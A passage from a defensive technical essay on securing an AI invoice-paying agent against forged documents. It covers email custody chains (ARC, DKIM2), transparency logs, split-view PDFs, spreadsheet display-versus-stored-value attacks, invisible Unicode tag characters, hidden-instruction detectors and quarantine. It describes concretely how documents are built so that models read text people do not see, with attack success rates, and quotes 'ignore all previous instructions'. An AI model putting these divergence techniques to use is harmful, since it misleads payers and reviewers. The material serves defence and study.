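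The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an experimental protocol from 2019, was meant to help recipients accept such messages. The co-op's server would note that Harrow's signature was valid on arrival, and sign the note. The customer could verify the note but would still have to decide whether to trust the co-op, and ARC does not record what the co-op changed. *Concluding the ARC Experiment* (Adams and Levine, 2025) reports that attackers altered messages after a trusted server had signed such a note, then sent them to recipients who relied on it. It also reports that only about 10,000 domains had sent ARC-signed mail, compared with 9.5 million DKIM records found over the same period.

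Their later text, *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (2026), leaves out both points but keeps the main objection that receivers would need to know the reputation of a vast and changing set of forwarders. Nobody has built a system to track this for the whole internet, so early users relied on lists of approved forwarders. ARC has not formally ended, though. Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026) reports that on 14 November the chair of the responsible working group proposed revisiting ARC's status once its successor, DKIM2, is finished.

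### How DKIM2 records each hop

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Revision 09 came out on 1 November. A company cannot yet count on its suppliers to use DKIM2, but the design shows what a fuller custody record for email would contain.

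1. Harrow's server hashes the headers and the body, including any attachments, and stores the hashes as version 1 of the message. The hash leaves out some headers, such as the delivery notes that each server adds.
2. Harrow's server adds signature 1, which covers those hashes, the time, Harrow's domain, and the envelope's sender and recipients.
3. The co-op's server changes the subject and text, so it stores new hashes as version 2. It includes a recipe, a set of instructions for rebuilding version 1. Here the recipe supplies the old subject line and copies every line of the body except the footer.
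4. The co-op's server adds signature 2 with the new envelope addresses. This signature also covers both versions' hashes, the recipe and signature 1.
5. The customer's server compares the latest signed addresses with the envelope it actually received. It then undoes the changes and checks every earlier version and signature.

The resulting record looks like this.

| | Signature 1 | Signature 2 |
|---|---|---|
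| Signing domain | Harrow | Co-op |
| Envelope sender | Harrow's billing address | The list's address |
| Envelope recipient | The list's address | The customer's accounts-payable address |
| Message version | 1 | 2, with a recipe for version 1 |

The list's address appears both as the recipient in signature 1 and as the sender in signature 2, which links the two hops. Write dᵢ for the signing domain at hop i, fᵢ for the envelope sender, Rᵢ for the set of recipients and n for the last hop. In the ordinary case, the customer's server requires that

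domain(fᵢ) matches dᵢ, for every i
domain(fᵢ) matches the domain of some address in Rᵢ₋₁, for every i > 1
fₙ is the actual envelope sender, and Rₙ includes every actual recipient

A match may include subdomains, so a company can send bills from a subdomain for billing and sign with its main domain. For the contents, write Mₖ for version k of the message, rₖ for its recipe and hₖ for the recorded hashes. The server computes

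Mₖ₋₁ = rₖ(Mₖ)

and requires H(Mₖ₋₁) = hₖ₋₁ for each earlier version. It also checks that Harrow's signing domain matches the visible From address.

Suppose the co-op's server replaces Harrow's account number. If its recipe omits the change, the rebuilt version 1 will not match Harrow's hashes and the check will fail. If the recipe declares the change, the check will pass, and the customer can see the original number and which domain changed it. Clayton and colleagues state that a pass does not mean the declared changes are benign. An invoice system that checks only for a pass would pay into the new account. The system should give the agent the rebuilt version 1, or hold the invoice when a recipe declares changes to anything beyond the subject and footer.

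DKIM2 also makes replay harder. Apple's signature would name the attacker's mailbox as the recipient, so resending the message to a victim would fail the envelope check. The attacker could get the message through by adding a signature from the domain that received it, but that signature would identify the domain. A forwarder that sends copies to several addresses must also flag that it has done so, and large mail providers can look for identical messages that arrive without the flag.

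Counting copies of a message does not help a company that receives only one. The path from Apple to the attacker to the victim would still verify in full, because the message did travel that way. The customer needs its own list of expected forwarders, including the co-op, and should hold invoices that arrive through any other forwarder. The list should not include a large free mail provider, because attackers and honest people use the same domains. In Kaseya's PayPal example, the attacker's mailbox was on a Yahoo domain.

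#### Gaps that DKIM2 leaves

Pressing "Forward" usually creates a new message, so the DKIM2 record starts again with the person who forwards it. If an agent had forwarded the fake invoice from the October 2026 campaign this way, the new record would have started inside the company, with no trace of the outside sender. The company would need its own link from the forwarded message to the one that arrived. A thief sending mail from Harrow's real mailbox would also leave an ordinary first signature from Harrow.

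Security gateways, which are servers that scan mail, remove attachments and rewrite links, cause another gap because they often change a message too heavily for a recipe to undo. DKIM2 lets a gateway declare that it cannot restore the old body, but the message then no longer counts as fully verified. In *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface*, Moccia (2026) objects that the systems that change mail most are the least likely to write recipes, so everyone would take on the extra work of a mechanism that helps in few cases. Moccia also raises data-protection concerns, since a recipe can preserve text that a gateway removed, and proposes making body recipes optional.

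Gondwana and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expect a sender's outgoing gateway to hold the sender's signing key and act as the first hop. An incoming gateway normally works under contract to the recipient, who can trust it to check the earlier signatures. Those arrangements would cover Harrow's gateway and the customer's, but Moccia's objection would still apply to a gateway run by the co-op in the middle.

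A message fails if any of its signatures was more than 14 days old when the receiving server accepted it. This limits late replays, but a company re-checking a March invoice in June must know exactly when the invoice arrived. It is simpler to run the check on arrival and store the result somewhere outsiders cannot write to. A header line that reports "DKIM passed" is not a reliable record, because DKIM2 leaves such lines unsigned and anyone who handles the message in transit can add one.

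### Records beyond email

Many documents never travel by email, and those that do may go on to a shared folder or a contract archive. A company can record these later steps in a log, but whoever controls an ordinary log can rewrite it without being noticed.

An append-only transparency log makes rewriting detectable. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general design for such logs. The IETF published this work from its Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) group as RFC 9943 in June 2026, so it is further along than DKIM2. Harrow would sign a statement containing the invoice's hash and submit it to a log operator. The operator would check the statement against the log's admission rules, add it, and return a signed receipt, which Harrow could send with the invoice.

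Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree. Software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry changes the root. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of N entries takes about log₂ N hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Someone who kept an earlier root can also check that the current log only adds to the old one. Customers who compare roots will notice if the operator shows one history to Harrow and another to the buyer.

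The log contains only the entries people submit. In the SCITT design each statement has a single issuer, so a path through Harrow, the co-op and the customer would need statements from all three, linked by the invoice's hash. If the co-op submits nothing, its part of the path is missing, but the log is still valid. A false statement also stays in the log with its issuer's signature, which helps an investigator more than an agent about to pay.

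Organisations also need to describe a document's path in terms that other people's software can read. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a vocabulary for this called PROV. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing such as a file, an activity is something that happens to it, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. Standard relations connect them, for instance to state that one file was derived from another. PROV doesn't authenticate records, so a thief can write a correctly formatted one for a forged invoice. A signature has to bind the record to its author, and a log can then keep the record from disappearing.

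#### Closed invoice networks

Invoice networks shorten the path and restrict who can be on it. In Peppol, an international network for business documents, a supplier sends the invoice to an approved service provider, which passes it to the buyer's provider for delivery. The providers identify themselves to each other with certificates issued for the network. Some countries route invoices through the tax authority instead. In Italy, most invoices between domestic businesses have passed since 2019 through a state exchange system that checks each invoice's format and tax numbers before delivering it.

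Such a network removes the unknown forwarder. The certificate used between providers identifies the provider, not Harrow, so the buyer still depends on how carefully a provider checks the companies it admits. A tax authority's format check doesn't establish that Harrow delivered ten pumps or that the bank account on the invoice is Harrow's.

Kaseya's PayPal case is useful evidence because PayPal's invoicing system is also open only to account holders. The attackers opened or used an account, wrote a scam into a field that PayPal did not validate, and let PayPal issue the document, all without breaking into the system. A fraudulent company admitted to an invoice network could try the same thing with a payment note. The case doesn't show how common such fraud is on Peppol or state systems, which may well vet their members more strictly.

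Buyers can also lose the network's protection if they accept a PDF copy of an invoice by email. If a thief sends a copy with a changed account number, the agent should ignore it and pay from the invoice that came through the network.

### Re-saved, uploaded and copied

Suppose an employee opens a signed contract from Harrow and saves it in another program. The hash changes and the signature may disappear. The wording still originated with Harrow, but the employee has joined the custody path and could have altered it. A useful record would show that this employee produced file B from file A, with the time and both files' hashes. If the company kept file A, the agent can use that. Otherwise, the evidence for file B goes back only as far as the employee, and the company has to trust the employee or ask Harrow for another copy.

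An upload through a supplier portal leaves no email route to check, but the portal can log the account, the time and the file's hash. It should compute the hash before converting the file to another format. The log then shows that someone logged in as Harrow supplied these bytes, but not where the file had been before. The uploader may work for a bookkeeping firm that Harrow hired. If so, the log should name both the firm and Harrow, which PROV can express by recording the firm as an agent that acted on Harrow's behalf.

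Copied text is harder to trace because its history differs from that of the file it is in. Suppose a clerk at the buyer copies an account number from an email into a new supplier form. The form's custody record is complete, showing that the clerk created it, a manager approved it, and nobody has changed it since, but the number may have come from a thief. DKIM2 would not reveal this even if someone emailed the form, because a recipe restores the text from before a change and does not identify the source of new text. The company needs a separate entry for the number, pointing to the email it came from. PROV allows this, since an entity can be as small as one account number, but somebody has to make the entry. AI systems also lose the link between text and its source when they summarise or index a document.

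Recording the source of a single field is worthwhile for payment details. Doing it for every sentence in every report would be far too much work for most offices, so a company has to choose which facts an agent may act on and record the sources of those.

### What a break in the path justifies

A break is a stretch of the path for which the company has no reliable record. Someone could have changed, replaced or redirected the document during a break, but the break is weak evidence that anyone did. Adams and Levine describe forwarding as a pervasive cause of failed email checks, and most forwarders are harmless. American courts often admit evidence with a gap in its chain of custody and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

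How much a break matters depends on what else the buyer can check. If Harrow's signature on the PDF still verifies over the whole file, nobody changed the file during the gap. The remaining doubts are whether Harrow meant the invoice for this buyer and whether the buyer has already paid it. Harrow can settle most of this in advance by including the customer's name and purchase-order number in the signed invoice. The buyer then compares them with its own order and checks past payments for the invoice number. If someone replayed the invoice to the wrong company, the comparison would fail even under today's DKIM.

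If the file has no signature that still verifies, the company should treat the first identified holder after the gap as the source. A contract re-saved by an employee then counts as the employee's document, and an invoice sent on by an unknown forwarder as the forwarder's. Neither justifies the agent acting on Harrow's authority, so both belong in quarantine until someone finds the original or confirms the contents with Harrow.

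A record can appear unbroken and still omit someone who held the document without adding a signature or log entry. The signatures and entries that are present establish that certain domains or accounts handled the document. Premise 2 is therefore safest for the part of the path that the company records itself, from its own mail server or portal to the agent. For the earlier part, ordinary email today offers one signature from the sender's domain, if forwarders have left it intact.

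## Whether the model reads the text that was verified

Harrow's signature covers the bytes of an invoice file. The controller who approves the invoice looks at a page on a screen, and the agent reads extracted text. The page and the text can differ even when the file is unaltered, and the signature check will still pass. The company's third premise treats the file, the page and the text as one document, and so assumes that the model reads the text the organisation verified.

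### One file, three readings

A PDF stores most of its text as character codes. A viewer draws the page by looking up each code in a font and painting the matching shape. Software that extracts the text has to turn the same codes into letters, normally using a separate table in the file. If the table is missing, the software guesses from the names of the shapes or from the codes themselves, and different programs guess differently.

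Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that this separation is deliberate. The table lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts, and a PDF can also carry replacement text for accessibility. But the PDF standard does not require the shapes and the letters to agree. A page can therefore show one account number while the extracted text contains another, even with no hidden text on the page.

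Liu and Ming set out two conditions for a faithful extraction. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from D.

- *Soundness:* Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- *Completeness:* Xₑ(D) leaves out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the answer to the task. The extraction of Harrow's invoice is unsound if it includes a late fee that the page does not show, and incomplete if it omits a visible $400 credit. An extraction with a swapped account number is both unsound and incomplete, because it adds a false number and omits the true one.

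An invoice can meet both conditions with one extractor *e* and fail them with another, so "the text of the invoice" is not well defined until the company names the program that extracts it.

### Split-view PDFs

Liu and Ming call a PDF whose visible page and extracted text differ a split-view PDF. To find ways to produce one, they generated 532 groups of test files from a machine-readable description of the PDF standard. In 72 groups, different programs extracted different text from the same file. After merging duplicates and keeping only stable cases, they had 25 discrepancies in four families.

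| Family | Gaps | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The page is fully visible, but other data in the file assigns it different text |
| Hidden semantic injection | 11 | The extractor returns text that a person cannot see on the page |
| Reading-order split | 3 | The visible words come out in a different order |
| Font-decoding split | 8 | Font information is incomplete or irregular, and the extractor recovers the wrong characters |

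Only the hidden-injection family needs hidden text. A filter that removes hidden text can do nothing about the other 14 gaps.

They tested the gaps on 16 programs and services that process PDFs, and each gap worked on at least one. Ten of the programs can both display a page and extract its text. Of these ten, Adobe Acrobat extracted text that differed from the page it displayed on 9 gaps, and the open-source engine PDFium did so on 22.

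Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial AI services that accept PDFs from other software. The planted text contained ordinary false claims and answers, with no instructions to the model. Each service was exposed to between 12 (Gemini 3) and 21 (GPT-5.4) gaps. Liu and Ming counted a service as exposed to a gap if an attack succeeded even once in ten tries. This is a lenient rule, but in 161 of the 169 exposed combinations of service, gap and task, the attack succeeded at least eight times out of ten. In 1,260 control runs with the gap removed, no model gave the false answer.

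These tests date from March 2026, and vendors have since released newer models, but the software that prepares the file seems to matter more than the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability were exposed to the same 15 gaps, while GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's own service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A company therefore can't determine what text a model will read just from knowing which model it has bought.

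An outsider may be able to identify a company's extractor from its output on a few test files, because extractors fail in characteristic ways. Two files were enough to tell apart seven PDF loaders in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. An attacker who can see how the company's assistant answers questions about test files could use this to choose a gap that works on its extractor. The company can run the same test on its AI software suppliers, which seldom disclose their extractors.

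A valid signature limits who could have planted a split view. Apart from the flaws in signature checking described earlier, nobody can add a split view to Harrow's invoice after Harrow has signed it. Unsigned invoices lack this protection, as do contracts that the other party drafted. An honest signer can also pass on a split view without noticing, for instance by filling in a tampered template downloaded from the web.

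### Office files

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files leave even more room for disagreement. Each is a ZIP archive of linked parts, and a number may be in one part while the rule for displaying it is in another. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested ten widely used extractors by placing unique marker strings throughout test files and checking which ones came out. It found 31 places where at least one extractor departed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, an extractor returned content that the normal view hides, such as hidden rows or speaker notes. In the other 12, an extractor dropped visible content, such as footers and text boxes.

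#### A total of $1,000 or 1,000,000

Li's main example is a spreadsheet whose total cell stores the number 1,000,000. The cell's format tells Excel to divide by a thousand before showing the number:

displayed value = stored value ÷ 1,000 = $1,000

Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors ignored the format and returned 1,000,000. Suppose Harrow's bill arrives as such a spreadsheet. The controller opens it, sees $1,000 and approves it. The agent receives 1,000,000 and prepares a payment a thousand times too large.

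Checking the arithmetic would not help. When Li gave the extracted text to Claude Opus 5.5, the model found that the total matched the line items, because the extractor had returned both unscaled. A comparison with the purchase order, or a payment limit, would catch the error.

The format also has an honest use, presenting large figures in thousands. Under the heading "thousands of dollars", a displayed 1,000 correctly means $1 million. A model that receives the stored 1,000,000 under that heading could read it as $1 billion. So the company has to give the model the displayed number and its heading, rather than rely on the stored number.

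#### Five attacks on eight systems

Li turned the divergences into five attacks, none of which contains an instruction. In October 2026 Li ran each attack ten times on eight systems. Four were chat assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The other four were coding agents, which choose their own tools for opening a file, and included Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Antigravity. An attack succeeded if the system adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

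| Attack | What a person sees | What the attacker wants the model to read | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden injection | A report that mentions no security certification | The same report with a false certification | 65% |
| Silent omission | A pump manual with an 80 psi limit in the footer | The manual without the limit | 58% |
| Formatting divergence | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Spatial order inversion | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
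| Sub-word regrouping | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and at least one attack worked all ten times against each of the eight systems. Li used only a few documents per attack, so the percentages apply only to those files and are not a general failure rate.

Products from the same vendor gave very different results. The attacks succeeded in 80% of trials on Claude's chat assistant but 24% on Claude Code, and in 100% on Gemini but 22% on Google's Antigravity. The two coding agents that did well unpacked the file and inspected its parts. Antigravity, for example, reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

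Using a better model does not by itself prevent false answers if the model sees only the extracted text. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the output of a common extractor for four of the attacks, and all three gave the false answer every time. They answered correctly every time when given text extracted from a clean version of the document. The models could not work out a pressure limit that was missing from the text.

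The company cannot hold every file that contains one of these constructs, because ordinary files contain them too. In a sample of 2,229 real files, mostly from government sources, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, footers in 56% of Word documents, and a format that materially changes a displayed value in 7% of spreadsheets.

### Invisible characters

Text can also be hidden without layout tricks, because Unicode includes characters that most programs do not display. One block, the tag characters, contains invisible copies of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Someone can use these to write whole sentences that software receives but people do not see, as the senders of the October 2026 invoice campaign did.

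Microsoft built a filter to find such messages, and the first version flagged any email that contained a tag character. It kept catching harmless emails with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Each of these emojis is a plain flag followed by invisible tag characters, which for Wales spell "gbwls". After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from mail gateways and from researchers testing the technique. Daily matches then rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, when the phishing campaign that split words such as "funding" began using tag characters. These characters are rare enough in ordinary email to be a useful warning sign.

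How often a model obeys invisible text depends on its tools and on what it has been told about the encoding. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid short instructions in trivia questions and collected 8,308 answers from five models. With neither a hint nor a tool for running code, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rate was between 0 and 11%. With both the tool and an explanation of the encoding, some models complied almost every time. A supplier's invoice cannot normally add an explanation to the agent's standing instructions, so the lower figures are closer to the company's situation. However, the tested models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, are older than the ones most companies now use.

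Microsoft recommends stripping invisible characters before the text reaches the model. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but removing all of them causes damage. Graves warns that some Indian scripts and many emojis need zero-width characters. A fixed list of characters to remove will also miss some. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, though it notes that the result can change from one program to another. Its list omits the 256 variation selectors, which C2PA's plain-text method uses to store a manifest, because Unicode classifies them differently.

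For an invoice, it is easier to list the characters the company accepts than the ones it rejects. An account number needs only letters and digits, and an amount needs digits, a separator and perhaps a currency sign. The software can reject anything else in those fields without deciding which characters are invisible. Free text, such as a delivery note, needs the looser rule. Neither rule detects white text on a white page or a wrong number written in ordinary digits.

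### Looking for hidden instructions after extraction

Many defences look for suspicious wording in the extracted text. Extraction usually discards the position, colour and font of each word, and with them the evidence that a person could not see it.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) measured the effect of that loss. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, including invoices, and put hidden instructions into a third of them. PromptGuard, a Meta filter that reads only text, caught about 25% of the attacked files in the test set. A detector that used both the text and the structure of the file caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

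The comparison favors the combined detector, which had trained on thousands of files from the same generator, while PromptGuard had not. But the best detector using structure alone also did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.651 against 0.960 for the combined detector. F1 balances missed attacks against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Odd placement and odd wording together seem to be much stronger evidence of an attack than either alone.

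The benchmark also shows that such tests can easily mislead. A simple text classifier got a perfect score, partly by recognising marker phrases that the generator had left in the attacked files. The combined detector's success varied on types of attack that were missing from its training. For instructions hidden as acrostics, it rated the attacked file as more suspicious than its harmless twin in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore make no claim about arbitrary real PDFs.

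Like PIGuard, all these detectors look for text that tries to direct a model, so they would miss a hidden change to an amount.

### Reading page images

If software converts each page to an image and the model reads only the image, text that isn't visible on the page cannot reach the model. Li's tests of Notion, a document application that lets users choose among models, support this. All the models started with extracted text. The attacks succeeded every time with two of them and never with Grok 4.6, which also processed the rendered document.

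The objection to rendering documents and having a model read the images is that, by Li's estimate, it costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text. How much this matters depends on the volume. The image-based part of Li's own defence takes 12 seconds per document. At that rate, one machine could process a daily load of 2,000 invoices in less than seven hours, but an archive of a million files would take about 139 days. A company could reasonably read invoices as images and use a cheaper method for the archive.

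A vendor may make that choice without telling anyone. Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat was exposed to none of the 25 gaps in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, with the attack on the last page, it was exposed to 21. They infer that the service switches without notice from images to extracted text for long documents, probably to save money. An attacker could trigger the switch by adding blank or irrelevant pages. The company should split or hold long documents so that length does not determine how the model reads them.

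Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns pictures of text into characters, introduces errors of its own. It can misread a digit. The check digits built into an international bank account number (IBAN) will catch that, but an amount has no check digits. OCR can also read text that people cannot see. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, had to blur low-contrast areas before running OCR because it could read near-white text on a white page.

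### Comparing the two views

Software can compare the page with the extracted text instead of choosing between them. PhantomLint, Murray's tool for PDFs and web pages, does this.

1. It extracts the text block by block and looks for phrases that resemble instructions to a model.
2. For each suspicious block, it finds the smallest area of the page that contains the block and makes a picture of it.
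3. It runs OCR on the picture.
4. It reports suspicious words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result.

PhantomLint's main strength is that it requires no knowledge of how someone hid the text. It raised three alarms on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference, all false, and found the hidden instruction in each of 113 real documents. Murray had collected most of those documents by searching the web for well-known phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", and the tool looks for similar phrases, so this was a favourable test. The tool took 68 seconds to check each conference paper on a laptop.

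For payments, the tool has two larger gaps. It compares a line only if the line looks like an instruction, so a changed account number would pass. It also checks only for words that the page lacks, which tests soundness but not completeness. It would miss a dropped footer, and it would miss "Client indemnifies Contractor" because the page contains all three words.

A company can close most of this gap cheaply by comparing only the fields the agent will act on. The software would read the supplier, amount, currency and account number from both the page image and the extracted text, and hold the invoice if any differ. It would not check the order of sentences in the delivery terms.

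A quick scan can be used to choose which other files need a full comparison. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 gaps and takes under 0.3 seconds per PDF, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. It found strong signs of a semantic override in only 0.46% of 5,000 PDFs from the web, but it flagged the fonts of almost 7% of academic papers. They inspected 30 of those cases by hand and found only ordinary typesetting, so they recommend using the scanner to sort files, not to reject them.

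### Rebuilding the human view

Li's defence, called Prism, starts from the observation that the Office file standard settles most of what a person sees. Whether a row is hidden, whether a footer belongs to the page and how a format changes a number are all written in the file. Software can work them out without drawing anything. For a file f, Prism computes

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

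It reads from the inside out, collects every piece of content, discards what the normal view hides, applies the display formats, puts the pieces in order, and joins them into text. For the spreadsheet above, the display step turns 1,000,000 into 1,000. The whole process takes about half a millisecond per document, while the common extractor Li used for comparison takes 63 milliseconds.

Some details cannot be determined from the file alone, mainly the position of floating text boxes. For these, Prism renders the document with two separate programs, has a model read both images, and keeps the text if the two readings agree on its order. Otherwise, it reports the passage as ambiguous. About 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and nearly all presentations contain material that needs this slower step.

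Prism undid all five attacks. Li also made 28 new files with variations on four of the attacks and asked three models questions about each file. Ordinary extraction misled the models in all 84 answers, while Prism's text misled them in none. When Prism was used as a checker alongside an existing extractor, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, and several of those five did contain text outside the visible area or a similar divergence.

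Li built both the attacks and the defence, so the results are best read as evidence that the method works on the constructs it covers. It does not yet cover chart text in spreadsheets, and half-point type got past the fast step. To avoid flagging untidy slides, the checker accepts lines in a different order, so it can miss the indemnity attack when each text box counts as a line. Replacing the extractor with Prism avoids this weakness.

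One of Li's cases has no correct answer. A Word contract reads "the contract is valid", but a floating text box containing "not" is anchored in the sentence. A person may read "the contract is not valid", depending on where their program places the box. Two common extractors drop the box, and another puts its text after the paragraph. Because people can honestly read the same file differently, the company should hold it and ask for a version without the box.

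### Binding the text as well as the file

If a signature on the file does not fix what the model reads, the company can add a record that does. When Harrow's invoice f arrives and passes its origin check, the company's software extracts the text t once, compares it with the page, and signs a record of the result:

t = E(f)
r = (H(f), name, version and settings of E, H(t), date)
s = Sign(company's key, r)

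Before any text goes to the agent, a separate program hashes it and checks that the hash is in a signed record for that invoice. The company has to sign this record because Harrow cannot know which extractor its customers use. If a person approved the page, the record should also include a hash of the page image they saw.

W3C's XML Signature standard, whose version 1.1 dates from 2013, is an old precedent for signing processed text. A signature can list a series of transformations, and the hash covers their output instead of the raw file. The signature therefore doesn't protect anything the transformations discard, a limit that W3C's security guidance covers under the heading "Only What is Signed is Secure". The standard recommends the least powerful transformation that will do the job, which is sensible advice for choosing an extractor too.

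The precedent also shows how the method can fail. The recipient of such a signature must use the transformed data and ignore the original. SSOReady, a company that makes login software, quotes that rule as an example of a flaw inherent in the design, because the design relies on the recipient's program to follow it. The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. The company using the agent may check the record for the extracted text and then let the agent open the PDF with a tool it chooses, as coding agents do. The agent should have access to the recorded text but not to the original file.

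The record proves that a particular program produced this text from this file, but not that the text is accurate. If the extractor misread the amount as 1,000,000 and nobody checked it against the page, the company has signed the wrong amount. An investigator can later use the record to identify which extractor made the error and find every other invoice it processed.

Software updates create a smaller problem, because a new version may extract different text from the same contract. The company should keep using the recorded text until someone has checked the new version's output. If a model transcribes the page from an image, running it again may produce different words, so the stored text is the only reliable copy of what the agent received.

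In 2003, a contributor to a mailing list of the standards body OASIS pointed out that no signature can tie what a user sees to the data with mathematical certainty, because the displayed page also depends on the browser version, the installed fonts and the screen. Storing an image of the page removes much of this doubt, provided that the person approved that image and not their own view of the file.

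If a hosted AI service extracts the text, the company cannot complete the record, because the service may not reveal which extractor it uses and can change it at any time. The company would have to extract the text itself and send the service that text instead of the invoice file.

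## Holding unverified documents in quarantine, and releasing them

The company uses the checks on origin, path and text to identify the documents it can vouch for. These checks are useless if the agent can still read the others. The fourth premise is that the company quarantines everything it has not verified.

### What quarantine means

Apart from any stated exceptions, a quarantined document should have no influence on the agent, and the company can test for this. Let u be a request, R the released documents, Q the quarantined ones, and A what the agent does. Quarantine works if

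A(u, R, Q) = A(u, R, Q′)

for every request and any two sets of quarantined documents, Q and Q′. In other words, swapping one batch of held files for another should make no difference. A tester can approximate this by quarantining a file that contains an invented telephone number for Harrow Pumps, then asking the agent for Harrow's number.

A sender's message can reach an agent even when the document is held in a locked folder. For example, the system might post a notice that it is holding "Harrow has changed banks, use the new account.pdf". The sender chose that file name, so an agent that reads the notice has read the sender's message. Subject lines and search previews expose the sender's text in the same way. Notices should identify held files by the company's own reference numbers.

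Quarantining a genuine document can also do harm. If the company quarantines a genuine contract amendment that lowers Harrow's prices, the agent will keep paying the old price, and the equation will still be satisfied. Someone who knows about the amendment can pause the payment. Pausing payments automatically whenever a quarantined file mentions Harrow would be a mistake, because any stranger could then block payments to Harrow by sending junk.

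When a company quarantines a file, it keeps the file and may still release it, whereas a rejection makes a genuine supplier start again. Quarantine also differs from a malware sandbox, which is an isolated computer where security software opens a file and monitors what it does. A company may well run quarantined files through a sandbox, but the sandbox would not detect a thief's account number on an invoice, because the invoice contains no program.

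A warning label is weaker than quarantine. Many companies label incoming email "external", and a developer can add a similar label to text before a model reads it. But the model still reads the text and may ignore the label.

### Biba, Clark and Wilson

Keeping trusted programs away from untrusted data is an idea from military computing. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, at the American research organisation MITRE, proposed giving every program and every file an integrity level. Under the strictest of Biba's policies, a program s can use a file o only within these limits:

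s may read o only if level(s) ≤ level(o)
s may change o only if level(o) ≤ level(s)

Now suppose that information passes along a chain, with each program sᵢ reading file oᵢ and then writing to file oᵢ₊₁. The two rules give

level(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ level(sᵢ) ≤ level(oᵢ)

so the level can never rise along the chain. A stranger's low-level invoice could not affect a high-level payment order, however many programs stood between them.

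The accounts-payable agent needs a high level because it writes payment orders, but the first rule then forbids it to read invoices, which all come from outside. Applied literally, the rule would stop the company from paying anyone.

Biba also described looser policies. In one, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest file it has read. An agent that opened a stranger's invoice could no longer write payment orders until someone restarted it. Biba disliked this policy because a program's own reading could leave it unable to do its work. Some designs for letting agents read unverified documents resemble it nonetheless. A second variant lowers the level of the files as well. Biba noted that this variant reveals a bad change but doesn't prevent it, and a warning label can do little more.

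The strict policy has no way for outside data to become trusted. David Clark and David Wilson provided one in 1987, in a paper comparing military and commercial security. They divided data into constrained items, whose integrity the system ensures, and unconstrained items, such as text a user types. Only certified procedures may change constrained items. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must make only valid changes or none, whatever the input, and must either convert the input into a constrained item or reject it.

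An engineer can certify that a short program will handle every possible input correctly if all it does is accept an account number that matches the one on file. Nobody can give that guarantee for a language model reading free text, so the agent should not be the procedure that turns an unverified invoice into a trusted one. Quarantine also adds an outcome that Clark and Wilson's rule lacks, which is to hold a document while someone finds out more.

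Clark and Wilson took much of their model from bookkeeping. They wanted different people to authorise a purchase, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and approve the payment, so that no one person could invent a debt and pay it. They also barred anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. By the same logic, whoever writes the company's release rules should not release invoices.

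### Guarding every route

A company usually starts by putting a filter on its mail server, then another on its supplier portal. But documents also arrive through shared folders, chat uploads and calendar invitations, and inside other files. New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, warns in *Content Filtering* (2025) that archive files can carry content past a filter that does not open them. It advises government agencies to extract the contents and put each file through the same checks.

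The contents of an unverified document can also reach an agent through other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote jointly, describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose output other agents come to rely on without checking. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. Similarly, an accounts-payable agent that accepts the procurement agent's summary of an invoice has in effect read the invoice.

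It is safer to put the check where the agent reads documents, because nobody can be sure of having found every route by which they enter. The agent gets one tool for opening documents, and the tool opens only files that have a release record. If someone then creates a new shared folder and forgets to guard it, the mistake leads to a complaint that the agent cannot see a file rather than to a fraudulent payment. This works only if the agent has no other way to read documents. A general-purpose command line, a web browser or direct access to the mailbox would each bypass the tool.

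A company that installs quarantine must also decide what to do with the documents its agent already searches, which may number a million. Releasing them all would mark anything an attacker had already planted as trusted. The company could instead start with an empty release list and add the contracts and price lists it uses.

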